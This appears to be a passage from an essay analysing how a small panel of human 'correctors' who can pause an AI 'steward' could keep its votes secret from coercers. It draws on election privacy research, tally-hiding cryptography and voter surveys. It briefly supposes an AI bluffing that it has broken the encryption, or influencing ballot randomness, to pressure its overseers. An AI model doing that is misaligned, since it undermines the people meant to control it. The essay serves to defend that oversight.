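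Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Privacy*, give an example with much larger numbers. In March a professor writes that 202 of a university's 3,005 first-year students come from families earning over $350,000 a year. In April a colleague writes that 201 of 3,004 do. A student who finds out that only John left between the two reports concludes that John's family earns over $350,000 a year.

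A large group offers no protection if everyone else votes the same way both times, but it helps a great deal if people sometimes change their minds. The next table gives the privacy level δ for the absent corrector's first vote on an evenly split panel when the coercer sees both counts.

| Chance that each colleague switches sides between votes | δ, panel of 5 | Right guesses | δ, panel of 101 | Right guesses |
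|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.68 | 84% | 0.13 | 57% |
| 20% | 0.49 | 74% | 0.10 | 55% |
| 50% | 0.38 | 69% | 0.08 | 54% |

In the last row, the second vote is unrelated to the first, so the coercer learns only what he learned from the first count.

### Leftover slips in Israeli polling stations

Ashur, Dunkelman and Talmon (2016), in *Breaching the Privacy of Israel's Paper Ballot Voting System*, worked out how far a patient observer could take such comparisons. An Israeli voter goes behind a curtain, takes a slip with a party's name on it from a tray, seals it in an envelope and puts the envelope in the ballot box. In 2013 the tray held a stack of slips for each of 34 parties. The observer needs three kinds of information:

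- the result for each ballot box, which officials publish;
- the time at which each person voted, which party representatives at the polling station record so that their parties can chase supporters who haven't turned up;
- regular counts of the slips left in the tray, which the same representatives could make, for instance by weighing the stacks, when they go behind the curtain to check that none has run out.

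An observer who counts the slips twice can tell from the missing ones how the people who voted between the counts voted as a group. A typical station had 366 voters, so with half-hourly counts each group has about a dozen people. If all the missing slips belong to one party, the observer knows how everyone in the group voted. Otherwise, he knows only which parties each person could have chosen.

At the next election, each person votes among a different dozen people. If slips for parties A, B and C disappeared around the time Alice voted in the first election, and slips for B, D and E in the second, she must have chosen B, assuming she votes for the same party each time. The observer then subtracts her vote from both groups, which shortens the list of possible parties for everyone else in them. When he can't identify anyone else with certainty, he accepts the most likely remaining match and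 continues.

| Elections observed | Slips counted | Exact party recovered | Political group recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the station's largest) | – | 38% | 54% |
| 3 | Every half-hour | 63% | 73% |
| 6 | Every half-hour | 90% | 93% |
| 6 | Every hour | 59% | 69% |
| 6 | Every two hours | 38% | 53% |

The political groups are broad, such as left, right and centre. With counts every two hours, six elections' worth of observation works no better than guessing.

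Ashur and colleagues got these rates from a simulation and did not recover any real person's vote. They took the real 2013 results from 9,879 polling stations, invented voters to match them, and spread those voters randomly through the day according to the turnout figures. Each invented voter chose the same party in every election, but surveys suggest that only 50 to 60 percent of Israelis stayed with their party from 2009 to 2013. If 60 percent stayed each time, independently of what they had done before, only 8 percent would choose the same party in six elections in a row.

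Ashur and colleagues still expect a fairly high success rate, because only one of the 120 seats in parliament moved between the political groups from 2013 to 2015. But that is a net figure, so voters who switched in opposite directions would cancel out. The 93 percent is therefore best read as what the method could achieve against people whose opinions don't change. The method worked better at smaller polling stations.

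### How evidence builds up against a corrector

Correctors may fit that assumption better than Israeli voters do. They would vote on the same steward repeatedly, for instance whenever a temporary pause came up for renewal, and how much a person trusts the steward may not change for years. But new evidence would sometimes change several people's minds at once, which would make the counts harder to compare.

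If the same five people hold the same opinions and vote three to two every week, a coercer learns nothing from the tenth count that he didn't learn from the first. He learns more when the membership changes while opinions stay the same, as in the hospital example, or when one corrector always votes the same way while her colleagues decide case by case.

Suppose four of the five correctors are each equally likely to approve or refuse each motion, and the coercer knows that the fifth always votes the same way. To work out which way, he only has to add up the approvals, which will average about three per vote if she always approves and about two if she always refuses. He guesses correctly 69 percent of the time after one count, 75 percent after two, 87 percent after five and 94 percent after ten.

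For *Privocracy*, Camponês, Pereira and colleagues (2026) built a system similar to a panel, in which a small group votes secretly on whether a computer may carry out sensitive commands. They analysed what an observer could learn from the counts of repeated votes on the same command. Each count rules out some combinations of votes, and by their account the observer has learned all he can after at most as many counts as there are voters. He may be able to work out every vote if each voter has a different weight. When all the weights are equal, the voters are interchangeable, so the researchers consider the leak minimal unless the vote is unanimous.

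Their observer, however, does not know whose votes each count includes. A coercer who knows that Corrector 4 was in hospital can tell which counts include her vote, so equal weights don't protect her.

### Paying correctors to stay away

Definitions of ballot secrecy usually protect how people vote but not whether they vote. The definition of δ by Küsters and colleagues lets an observer notice an abstention. They note that treating abstention as one more option on the ballot would close this gap. Qiao and colleagues treat it this way when they calculate the lowest δ any system could reach.

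The gap matters more on a panel that counts only approvals, where an absence has the same effect as a refusal, as silence does in threshold signing. Hiding participants' names is not enough if the panel announces how many were missing. If each of the other four correctors abstains 5 percent of the time and is otherwise equally likely to approve or refuse, the δ for telling an abstention from an approval is 0.81.

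Forced abstention also undoes much of what the panel gains by hiding its count. In the earlier bribery example, publishing only the outcome instead of every vote raised the price of a corrector's refusal from $48,600 to $1 million. If the coercer can see who attends, he can pay her to stay away, and the price falls back to $48,600. He could disguise the payment, for example as a fee for a lecture on another continent.

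A coercer can also keep a corrector from voting at all. Keeler and Smyth include confiscating a voter's credentials and physically blocking her way among the forms of forced abstention. On a three-of-five panel where four correctors favour a pause, keeping two of them away is enough to prevent it.

*Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* (Morgan and Vardy, 2012) models a buyer who can pay people to vote or to abstain. Paying for abstention is never his best strategy when votes are public, but when they are secret, he does best to pay lukewarm supporters to vote and lukewarm opponents to stay home. In this model, the secret ballot increases the share of people who act against their own preferences. Dal Bó's examples, in which secrecy makes bribery more expensive, exclude paid abstention because every member votes.

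The model has some historical support. *Turnout and Rural Corruption* (Cox and Kousser, 1981) compared turnout in New York state from 1870 to 1916 with newspaper stories about elections. Around the time the state adopted the secret ballot, newspapers reported less vote-buying and more payments to people who stayed home.

### Hiding absences or making them rare

*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* notes that one way to fully resist forced abstention is to hide who voted. In *Publicly auditable privacy-preserving electoral rolls* (2024), officials do this by adding a dummy entry for everyone who doesn't turn up. The paper's proof that a coercer can't detect an absence leaves out cases in which auditors inspect the coerced voter's own entry, which would happen often on a panel of five. Dummy ballots would stop a coercer from confirming that a corrector had abstained, so he could no longer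 reliably buy her absence. But they would not help a corrector he had locked up, because her dummy ballot would count as a refusal.

Compulsory participation would make absences rare. *TRIP* (2022), a design for coercion-resistant registration, cites Australia, where people have to register and vote. A fine would hardly outweigh a serious threat, but the rule would make every absence a warning sign. The panel should not enforce it by refusing to count until everyone has voted, because a coercer could then block a pause by keeping one corrector away. Most of the boardroom protocols have this weakness.

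A deputy who votes whenever a corrector misses the deadline would be safer. Camponês and colleagues do this by passing an absent member's vote to a colleague she trusts, and they cap how much weight one person can collect. A panel of five would need a strict cap, because a corrector with two colleagues' votes and her own could order a pause alone. Deputies from outside the panel would avoid this problem, but they would have to follow the evidence as closely as the correctors and would need protection too.

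Another option is to set the threshold as a share of the votes cast, as Privocracy does. If four of five correctors favour a pause and a majority of those voting is enough, a coercer has to keep three of the four away to block it, rather than the two needed when a pause requires three approvals. But if only two correctors favour the pause, a coercer can force it through by keeping two of the three opponents away, so that it passes by two votes to one. Absences can't force a correction through when it needs a fixed number of approvals, though they can still block it.

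### Fixed voting times

The fixed voting times and automatic messages that hide refusals in threshold signing could also hide absences. Moser and Louistisserand (2026), in *MultiBallot*, considered a similar routine for Swiss petitions, where signing always means "yes", so taking part reveals a person's opinion. At least five petitions are open at any time, and in their system a person who signs one sends a fresh ciphertext for all of them, so nobody can tell which one she signed. But if she sends nothing, others can see that she hasn't signed any. To hide that, everyone would have to submit at least a blank update before each count, which Moser and Louistisserand expect people to find tiresome. An authority could send the blanks instead, but people would have to trust it more.

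Voting on a schedule delays urgent corrections. If the panel votes once a day and an emergency can begin at any hour, the average wait for the next vote is twelve hours. Hourly votes cut the average to half an hour, but they also give the coercer 24 counts a day to compare. He could infer that somebody had started to worry when the count first rose from zero to one.

The computing for a vote takes little time. In tests of Privocracy, it took between 0.2 and 2.9 seconds with four voters, depending on the network, and about 100 seconds with around 60. These times don't include how long people take to decide, which would be much longer.

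Privocracy has an emergency mode that can stop before everyone has voted. If the threshold is a share t of the votes, the system first checks the count when it has received a share of

1 − (1 − t)/2

When approval takes three of five votes, t is 0.6 and the check comes after four votes. If at least three of the four approve, the command goes ahead. If at most one does, it fails. If exactly two do, the system waits for the fifth vote to decide.

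Ending a vote as soon as the result is settled saves time but can expose the last voter. Anyone who knows the system is still waiting for her vote can infer it from the outcome. If each of her four colleagues is equally likely to vote either way, this happens 37.5 percent of the time. In the boardroom protocols, an early result helps the last voter herself, but here it helps people watching her. A panel could prevent this by always waiting until a fixed deadline, even when four votes have already settled the question.

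### Drawing a new panel by lot

If a different panel decided each motion, a coercer would have less time to find its members and fewer votes by the same people to compare. How much this helps depends on how many people are eligible. Two panels of five share at least one member 99.6 percent of the time when drawn from a pool of ten, but only 2.5 percent of the time when drawn from a pool of 1,000.

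Drawing panels by lot from a small pool can weaken secrecy, because it keeps putting the same people into different groups, as successive elections did in the Israeli simulation. If one member is replaced, everyone else votes as before, and approvals rise by one, then the new member approved and the person she replaced had refused.

Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig (2025), in *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions*, estimated the preferences of individual judges on a Swiss asylum court from the joint decisions of its three-judge panels. Their method suits small groups whose membership changes repeatedly for reasons unrelated to the members' preferences, as happens when members are drawn by lottery. It has to allow for unequal influence, since the chair's preference, not the majority's, determined the decision in 45 percent of cases. The method estimates how a judge tends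 to decide, not how she voted in a particular case, but a coercer could use such tendencies to choose whom to threaten before the next vote.

A pool of 1,000 people would largely solve this problem, but somebody would have to train and register them all. Drawing the panel only when a motion arises gives the coercer the least warning, but its members then have to study the evidence while the steward keeps running. Drawing it a month ahead avoids that delay but gives the coercer a month to find the members. Neither choice reduces what a single count reveals about the five people who vote.

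### Limits on repeated motions

The panel could forbid a second vote on the same correction for, say, a month. This would prevent the comparison in the hospital example, or at least give people time to change their minds. But a coercer who blocked a pause once would be safe from another vote for a month, however badly the steward behaved. An exception for new evidence would help, but somebody would have to decide what counted as new, and a coercer could pressure that person instead.

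The panel could instead vote again at any time, and withhold the count whenever its membership had changed. This would add no delay, but people could still compare the outcomes. Suppose a pause passes with Corrector 4 present, and the vote to renew it fails without her. If the others voted the same way both times, anyone who knows this can infer from the two outcomes that she approved the pause.

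## Publishing less than the full count

A steward only has to know whether enough correctors approved. Anything more that the panel publishes gives a coercer extra evidence, but outsiders may want the count so they can judge the outcome for themselves. Tally-hiding systems are designed to address both concerns by computing the outcome and proving it correct without disclosing the count.

### Comparing a number nobody can see

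Voting in Ordinos, which Küsters and colleagues designed, works much as it does in Helios. Each corrector posts an encrypted vote, and anyone can add up the votes while they are still encrypted. The difference comes afterwards, because the trustees never decrypt the sum:

1. They encrypt the threshold, so that they have two ciphertexts to compare.
2. They jointly run a protocol that turns these into a third ciphertext, which contains 1 if the sum has reached the threshold and 0 if it has not.
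3. They decrypt only the third ciphertext and publish the answer, with zero-knowledge proofs that they followed the rules.

The second step is the hard one, since adding encrypted numbers is much easier than finding out which is larger. Tassa and Dery (2024), in *Towards Secure Virtual Elections*, describe a method that is simple enough to follow by hand. It uses Shamir's secret shares instead of encryption. For a panel of five with a threshold of three, the talliers (the people who count the votes) subtract 2 from the number of approvals, multiply by −2 and keep the remainder after division by 23:

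| Approvals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals minus 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Remainder | 4 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 19 | 17 |

The remainder is odd exactly when the pause has passed, so the talliers need only its last binary digit. They can compute that digit from their shares without combining them, but this takes 13 rounds of messages and, even for numbers this small, more than 400 multiplications. Tassa and Dery assume that the talliers follow the protocol and that fewer than half of them collude. In Ordinos, by contrast, the proofs would expose a trustee who cheated in the comparison.

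In the Ordinos tests, one comparison took about ten seconds, and a yes-or-no vote needs only one comparison. But a single trusted party generated the trustees' key shares in the prototype. On a real panel, that party could open every ballot. The trustees could instead generate the shares jointly, which would take longer but could happen before the vote.

Hiding the count does not make it easier to alter votes unnoticed. Küsters and colleagues proved that Ordinos detects altered ballots as reliably as Helios does, whatever part of the result it publishes. Detection depends on voters checking their own ballots, so if each corrector checks with probability 0.8, someone who alters two ballots escapes detection at most 4 percent of the time.

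### Winner, ranking or full count

Küsters and colleagues also calculated how much an ideal system reveals when it publishes the full count, only the ranking of the candidates, or only the winner. In their example, voters choose among three candidates with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. Publishing the full count reveals the most, so it has the highest privacy level δ, and publishing only the winner reveals the least.

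The same probabilities could describe a panel of five that chooses between leaving the steward alone, pausing it and dissolving it. If the panel announces any ties, δ is 0.66 for the full count, just under 0.66 for the ranking and 0.35 for the winner. A panel this small gains almost nothing by publishing a ranking instead of a count. Küsters and colleagues found that the ranking offers no advantage when every candidate is equally popular. On a yes-or-no question the winner and the ranking are the same thing, so hiding the count offers no advantage to an evenly split panel of five.

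### Making an honest vote decide the outcome

Hiding the count helps most when the outcome is predictable. A coercer can therefore undo much of the benefit with a balancing attack, in which he uses the votes he controls to make the outcome uncertain. Küsters and colleagues imagine ten honest voters who each favour the first of two candidates with probability 0.9. If the coercer makes eight other voters support the second candidate, each candidate gets nine votes on average, and a single honest vote often decides the winner.

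Take a panel of nine on which a pause needs five approvals and each honest corrector approves with probability 0.9. If the coercer controls nobody, a corrector's vote decides the outcome only when exactly four of her eight colleagues approve, which has a probability of about 0.005. If he controls three correctors and makes them vote no, it decides the outcome whenever exactly four of the other five approve:

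5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.33

| Correctors he makes refuse | δ if the panel publishes the outcome | δ if it publishes the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Once he controls four refusals, a pause needs every honest vote, and hiding the count achieves nothing.

The attack also makes bribes cheaper. A corrector who values voting by her own judgement at $40,000 would not accept a bribe below about $8.7 million if the coercer controlled nobody and saw only the outcome. Her minimum falls to about $122,000 if he controls three correctors and has them refuse the pause. If the pause then fails, the coercer has reason to suspect the honest correctors, since the probability that any given one of them refused rises from 10 to 36 percent.

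The attack is of little use to someone who wants to force the same pause through, because he would have to order votes against it. It also works poorly on large panels. With 25 members and a threshold of 13, three controlled refusals leave δ below 0.0001. A panel that hides its count therefore needs enough members that a coercer can't easily control a substantial share of them.

### Letting the talliers see the count

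Some organisations already withhold their counts without any special cryptography. Their officials learn the full count and publish only the result, so voters have to take the officials' word for it. *Kryvos*, by Huber, Küsters and colleagues, lists the German Computer Science Association and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics as examples. Civica, a large election company, runs several dozen such elections a year.

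Kryvos, a system published in 2022, adds a proof to this practice. The talliers learn the total, and one of them proves in zero knowledge that the announced result follows from it. Helios can't do this, because the tallier who made the proof would need the whole private key and could then open every ballot. Kryvos avoids this by using commitments that can be added together, like the single numbers that correctors could publish for everlasting privacy. It can handle far more candidates and more complicated ballots than fully tally-hiding systems. A yes-or-no panel needs neither, so it would gain little by letting the talliers see the count.

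A coercer who bribes one tallier learns that count, which raises his δ on the panel of nine from 0.005 to 0.43 even if he controls no correctors.

*PQKryvos*, a 2026 version, replaces the cryptography with methods meant to withstand quantum computers, including lattice-based commitments. It offers one way to add up hidden votes, which the post-quantum standards do not.

*Audit-or-Cast* deals with a different weakness in Ordinos and Kryvos. It classes neither as receipt-free, because a voter can keep the random numbers behind her ballot and show them to a coercer. In its own protocol, the talliers mix fresh random numbers into her commitments before posting them. She can demand to see those numbers, but the talliers then discard that ballot and she has to start again. She never learns the fresh numbers in the ballot that is counted, so she cannot prove what it contains.

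The paper then claims that receipt-freeness implies coercion resistance. This is too strong, because a coercer who orders a corrector to stay away needs no receipt. The protocol also has one publicly known tallier compute the total, so a coercer who wants the count knows whom to approach.

### Adding noise to the count

A panel could instead publish an approximate count. Breckenridge and colleagues add random noise to the total and also announce the true winner, because the noise could make the losing side appear to have won. They draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, in which small errors are more likely than large ones.

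To see what this reveals, let Δ be the probability that a corrector's vote decides the outcome. When it does, the announced winner exposes her vote. When it doesn't, an observer has only the noisy count to go on. Breckenridge and colleagues prove a limit on what a briber can learn from the two together, and for one vote with Laplace noise it becomes

δ ≤ Δ + (1 − Δ) × (1 − e^(−1/(2s)))

where s is the spread of the noise. The published count is within 3s votes of the truth about 95 percent of the time. For a panel of five with a threshold of three, whose other members each approve with probability 0.9, the limit works out as follows:

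| How close the published count is, 95 percent of the time | Highest possible δ |
|---|---|
| Exact count | 0.66 |
| Within 3 votes | 0.42 |
| Within 6 votes | 0.26 |
| Within 15 votes | 0.14 |
| No count, only the outcome | 0.05 |

With only five voters on this panel, noise large enough to protect a corrector may put the published count off by six votes, so the public learns little from it. On a panel of 101, noise of up to ten votes lowers δ from 0.13 to about 0.08, and the public can still see roughly how the vote went.

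Noise also gives less protection if the panel votes repeatedly. If the same correctors hold the same views for ten votes, a coercer can average the ten published counts and cut the typical error by about two-thirds.

Breckenridge and colleagues tested adding noise to the published count that stayed within 10 percent of the total voting weight 95 percent of the time. They simulated bribery in token-governed organizations and measured how much the noise raised the price of reversing a result, compared with publishing every vote. On proposals where at least five voters would have had to switch sides, noise multiplied the price by an average of 4.1, while publishing only the winner multiplied it by 14.2. Across all the proposals, the factor for noise was only 1.5.

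The gain is smaller when a few voters dominate, as in the earlier example of five institutions with 40, 17, 16, 14 and 13 votes. Exact totals of 69 to 31 proved that A had approved, because its 40 votes could not be part of the 31. If the 31 were a noisy figure, the true total could be 40, with A alone refusing. But A decides the outcome unless the other four all agree. If each institution is equally likely to vote either way, announcing only the outcome lowers δ from 0.88 to 0.13 for the four smaller institutions, but only from 1 to 0.88 for A. Adding noise to the totals cannot lower δ further while the panel announces the true outcome.

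### Why differential privacy rules out an exact outcome

Adding noise is the usual way to achieve differential privacy, which requires that removing one person's data change the probability of any published result by no more than a fixed factor, e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Kuriwaki and colleagues show that no such factor exists when the true winner is always announced. Suppose a pause needs three approvals and passes by three votes to two. If one approval is removed, the probability that the panel announces "passed" falls from 1 to 0, and no finite factor can bound that change. To meet the standard, the panel would sometimes have to announce the wrong outcome. With ε at 1 and errors equally likely in both directions, it would have to be wrong at least 27 percent of the time when the vote was this close.

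That would be absurd for a panel that can pause an AI steward. Breckenridge and colleagues ran into the same conflict. The standard guarantees of differential privacy no longer held once they announced the true winner, so they had to prove their own limit. Liu and colleagues could apply a version of differential privacy to exact results only because they counted an observer's uncertainty about the other votes as part of the protection. A corrector has no such protection from a coercer who already knows how her colleagues voted.

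Some newer variants of differential privacy keep chosen totals exact and could protect the smaller groups within an election while leaving the overall result unchanged. Kuriwaki and colleagues note that no election office had yet used them. These variants would not help a single panel, because it has no smaller groups to protect.

### Merging and withholding small counts

Election officials usually rely on simpler methods. In Nevada, New Mexico and Florida, officials must not separately report a precinct's results for a voting method if too few people used it. The threshold is thirty votes in Florida and five or ten in the other two states. In Germany, officials merge any precinct with fewer than 50 votes into another.

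Kuriwaki and colleagues tested such thresholds on the ballots from Maricopa County. Withholding details for groups of five or fewer voters would have prevented 65 percent of the possible vote revelations. To prevent all of them, the county would have had to withhold details for groups of up to 31 voters, including more than 11,000 ballots that were not at risk.

The North Carolina General Assembly's law *Voting data maintained by precinct* requires counties to report results by precinct without compromising the secrecy of anyone's ballot. Counties cannot do both when everyone in a precinct votes the same way, because the results then reveal each person's vote. According to the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *To Protect the Secrecy of the Ballot in Second Primary* (2024), turnout in a May 2024 primary was so low that unanimous groups were unusually likely. The board removed the precinct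 results from its website the next day and left only larger totals.

The state also changes some of its results by undisclosed random amounts. It had not published its method when Kuriwaki and colleagues wrote, so researchers could not allow for these changes in their analyses. The state warns that the apparent winner in the altered figures may not be the certified winner.

A panel that followed these examples would have to base its rule on the panel's size rather than the vote's result. If it withheld the count only after a unanimous vote, withholding it would reveal that everyone had agreed. A fixed threshold of 30 votes would stop a panel of 25 from ever publishing a count, but would not keep members' votes secret on a panel of 101 that voted unanimously.

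A small panel could instead merge its own decisions over time. For example, a five-member panel could vote once a month, announce each outcome immediately, and publish only the total number of approvals for the year. If every member approves with probability 0.9 and decides each motion independently of the others, δ for one vote is about 0.2, compared with 0.66 when the panel publishes every count. Merging gives less protection to a corrector who consistently refuses than to one who casts a single unusual vote. If she refused all twelve motions, the yearly total would fall so much that a coercer who already suspected her could be almost certain.

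None of these methods hides votes from the officials who prepare the results. Kuriwaki and colleagues point out that the secret ballot was partly meant to protect voters from their own government, and officials see a unanimous count before they withhold it. For a panel, those officials would be the trustees, and any coercer with influence over them would see the count too.

### Opening only some of the ballots

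*Risk-Limiting Tallies* (Jamroga, Roenne and colleagues, 2019) proposes leaving many ballots sealed. After mixers have separated the encrypted ballots from the names, the trustees open them one at a time in random order. They stop once the votes they have seen bring the chance of announcing the wrong winner within a preset limit. A threatened voter can then say that her ballot was never opened.

Nearly unanimous votes, which expose the most people, need the fewest opened ballots. For a yes-or-no vote in which every ballot is the same, the minimum numbers are:

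| Chance of a wrong outcome | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots opened | 5 | 9 | 13 | 35 |

The number of ballots to open does not grow with the size of the electorate, so the method suits large electorates. A million voters who all agreed could leave nearly every ballot sealed, and a panel of 101 that accepted a risk of 0.1 percent could leave 88 sealed. A panel of nine that accepted a risk of 1 percent would have to open all or nearly all of its ballots. These figures assume that the same ballot can be drawn twice. Without repeat draws, a small panel could open slightly fewer.

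A small panel could avoid the risk entirely by opening ballots only until the outcome is certain. With a threshold of three, a panel of five could stop after three approvals or three refusals. If the other members each approve with probability 0.9, stopping early lowers δ from 0.66 to 0.49, which is much less protection than publishing only the outcome. If they are evenly split, stopping early does not help.

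In a close vote, the trustees may have to open nearly every ballot, so Jamroga and colleagues suggest switching to a tally-hiding method. They also warn that opening only some ballots does less against vote-buying, because a willing seller can mark her ballot distinctively and hope that it is opened. A voter can't mark a yes-or-no ballot this way. The random order matters more for a panel, since anyone who could choose which ballots the trustees opened first might change the outcome. Election auditors have generated random numbers with public dice rolls, which would be hard for the steward to influence.

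### What people lose when they cannot see the count

All these methods make it harder for outsiders to check the result or judge how close it was, but in different ways.

| Method | What outsiders can still check | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Tally-hiding, as in Ordinos | A proof that the outcome is right | The margin, and any check simple enough to do without software |
| Talliers know the count, as in Kryvos | A proof that the outcome is right | The same, although the talliers know the margin |
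| Noisy count with the true outcome | The outcome and a rough margin, if proofs accompany both | The exact margin, and the ability to add up results themselves |
| Merged or withheld counts | Totals for larger groups | Any check on the groups that officials hid |
| Partly opened ballots | The opened votes and the random order | Certainty about the outcome, and the votes left sealed |

Detailed results can help expose and deter fraud in public elections. In Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, according to Kuriwaki and colleagues, the government-controlled election board declared that the incumbent had won with 52 percent but withheld the results from individual polling stations, which showed that he had lost. They also cite an experiment in Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election, in which researchers substantially reduced tampering by telling polling-station managers that their counts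 would be photographed and published.

In both countries, the details helped because observers could check many separate counts against the national result. A panel has only one count, so if its trustees published a false one, outsiders would have no smaller totals to check it against. They would need the same kind of cryptographic proof that they need for a bare outcome. The correctors could notice a false outcome if they told each other how they had voted. If a pause was reported as failed and three of the five learned that they had all approved it, they would know that the outcome was wrong, even without a published count. In a receipt-free system, however, they could not prove it to anyone else.

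## Whether people under pressure trust and use a secret ballot

A secret ballot protects a corrector from a threat only if she believes that it is secret. Suppose a coercer who cannot see any votes tells her that he can, and threatens her with a harm T if she approves a pause. She thinks there is a probability d that he is telling the truth, and voting against her judgement would cost her c. She obeys him if

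d × T > c.

If c is $40,000, as in the earlier examples, and she thinks his story has a 1 percent chance of being true, a $4 million threat is enough. At 10 percent he needs to threaten $400,000, and at 50 percent only $80,000. He never intends to carry out the threat, so he can make it as large as she will believe.

### Landlords and their workers in Chile

The best evidence that secrecy can free people from real threats comes from Chile. Baland and Robinson (2008), in *Land and Power*, studied the votes of inquilinos, farm workers with long-term jobs on the large estates where they lived. Before 1958, each party printed its own ballot papers and a voter had to ask for the one he wanted, so others could easily find out his choice. Landlords registered their workers, taught them to sign their names because only literate people could vote, and went to the polls with them.

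A landlord could expel an inquilino who voted the wrong way, and most inquilinos were better off on the estate than they would have been as migrant labourers. In Baland and Robinson's model, landlords cannot see how hard each person works, so they pay more than a worker could earn elsewhere and rely on the fear of dismissal to keep him working. The same fear can make him vote as he is told. The landlord therefore gets the vote for less than a party would have to pay the worker directly, and can sell it to a party at a profit.

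In May 1958 a new law in Chile introduced a single official ballot paper that listed every party. Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of the country's 295 municipalities. The landlords' right-wing parties lost 16.2 percentage points of the vote in municipalities with relatively few inquilinos and 30.3 points in those with many. In 1957, the right's vote share was about 6 points higher in a municipality where the ratio of inquilinos to voters was 14 percentage points higher. By 1965 the ratio was no longer associated with the right's vote share.

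The right was losing support across the country in those years, but a national decline would not explain why it lost so much more where inquilinos were numerous. The connection was also stable in 1949, 1953 and 1957, so it was not already fading before the reform. The main weakness is that nobody knows how individual inquilinos voted, or even how many did. Baland and Robinson repeated the analysis under several assumptions about this and got similar results under all but the one they considered least plausible. The Christian Democrats were also growing quickly and appealed to rural voters, so they may have won over some inquilinos who had never been under pressure.

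In a follow-up paper, *The political value of land*, Baland and Robinson argue that control over votes makes landlords want more land and more workers. After the reform, land prices fell by about 26 percent in the areas where these ties were common, according to the abstract quoted by Bellemare in *Land and Politics*.

Elsewhere, ballots that were secret only in name had done much less. Baland and Robinson cite historians of Germany, where a poor man could often get only the ballot his squire favoured, and of France, where small differences in the paper's thickness, colour or size let officials work out how people had voted until 1913.

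In Chile, the connection between inquilinos and right-wing votes weakened in 1961 but did not disappear until 1965. Workers may have needed several years to trust the new ballot, or the other parties may have needed that time to start campaigning on the estates. A panel of correctors, though, might have to rely on its ballot the first time it votes.

By the same model, a corrector's generous salary gives power to whoever can take it away. An institution that can dismiss her at will has the same kind of hold over her as a landlord had over an inquilino. Fixed terms that nobody can shorten would remove that hold, but they would not protect what she does in the open. Baland and Robinson point out that employers can still punish visible political activity, such as joining a union or a demonstration, when ballots are secret. For a corrector, that would include asking for a vote on a pause or arguing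 for one at a hearing.

### How many people doubt that their vote is secret

American states adopted the secret ballot in the late nineteenth century, but many Americans still don't fully trust it. Dowling, Doherty and colleagues (2019), in *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy*, analysed a national survey of about 2,900 adults from December 2010:

| What respondents believed | Share |
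|---|---|
| Their votes are not kept secret | 12% |
| Politicians, union officials or employers could find out their vote without much difficulty | 36% |
| Elected officials can use voting records to find out their vote (asked of people who voted in person) | 36% |
| Their last ballot carried information that could identify it as theirs (asked of people who voted in person) | 11% |

The figure depends on the question asked. *Is There a Secret Ballot?* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2012) reports another survey, in which 25 percent of respondents did not believe their choices were kept secret. These surveys are more than fifteen years old, though the share who thought powerful people could easily find out how they voted hardly changed between 2005 and 2010.

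If correctors were as doubtful as ordinary Americans, a panel of five would often include someone whom a bluff could frighten:

| Share of people who doubt | Chance of at least one doubter among five | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 47% | 1% |
| 25% | 76% | 10% |
| 36% | 89% | 25% |

One frightened doubter can block a pause that needs all five approvals. If only three are needed, a bluffer usually needs more doubters than the panel has, unless some correctors already oppose the pause. These figures are probably too high, because correctors would know far more about their voting system than most voters do. But the threats against them would be more frightening, and a state or an AI that claimed to have broken the encryption would be easier to believe than a local politician.

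### What happened when officials reassured voters

Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2011) tested whether doubts expressed in surveys affect what people do. In *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?*, they report a randomized experiment run with Connecticut's Secretary of State before the 2010 election. Some registered voters received a letter explaining that poll workers record who voted but not how. Others read that poll workers may not ask about their choice and that nobody may campaign at the polling place, and a third group read both explanations. Comparison groups received letters on the same letterhead that did not mention secrecy, a letter about civic duty, or no letter.

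Among nearly 70,000 people who had registered recently and never voted, turnout was 17.0 percent without a letter. The secrecy letters raised it by 2.8 to 4.1 percentage points. None of the other letters had a statistically clear effect. Among people who had voted before, the secrecy letters made little or no difference.

This fits the survey, in which people who had never voted were more suspicious. For example, 20 percent of them expected the ballot to carry identifying information, compared with 11 percent of those who had voted. People may learn from voting that the ballot is secret, or those who already trust it may be more likely to vote.

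Later experiments found a smaller effect. *Nongovernmental Campaign Communication Providing Ballot Secrecy Assurances Increases Turnout* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2017) analysed similar letters that the Voter Participation Center, a private group, sent in six states in 2014. Among 281,929 recently registered non-voters, mostly under 55, the letters raised turnout by about one percentage point, which could not be distinguished from the effect of an ordinary reminder. In a separate experiment with 32,978 people aged 55 or older, the letters had no detectable effect.

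People may find an election official more believable than a private group, but the experiments took place in different elections and did not test this directly. Correctors might find an official less believable, since the government that runs the vote might also be coercing them. A corrector might trust an expert she chose to inspect the voting system, and she should not have to rely on the steward's assurance.

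Telling people that their vote will not be secret seems to discourage them from voting. Gerber and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and Russell before the Iowa caucuses, where party members choose candidates in front of their neighbours. Turnout was about 22 percentage points lower among people who were told that their vote would not be secret than among people who received an otherwise identical message. Only 232 people took part, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. On a panel that counts approvals, a member who stayed away for this reason would have the same effect on the result as one who refused.

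These experiments all measured whether people voted, not whether they obeyed someone who told them how to vote. The survey in which 25 percent of people doubted that their choices were secret comes closer to measuring obedience. Gerber and colleagues found that social ties, such as living in a union household, were more closely related to vote choices among those doubters. They could not assign doubts at random, so the doubters may have differed from other voters in ways the analysis missed.

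### How a coercer could fake the ability to see votes

A coercer who can predict votes can more convincingly pretend to see them. After each vote, he tells a corrector how she voted. If he is right 90 percent of the time, he will be right three times in a row 73 percent of the time.

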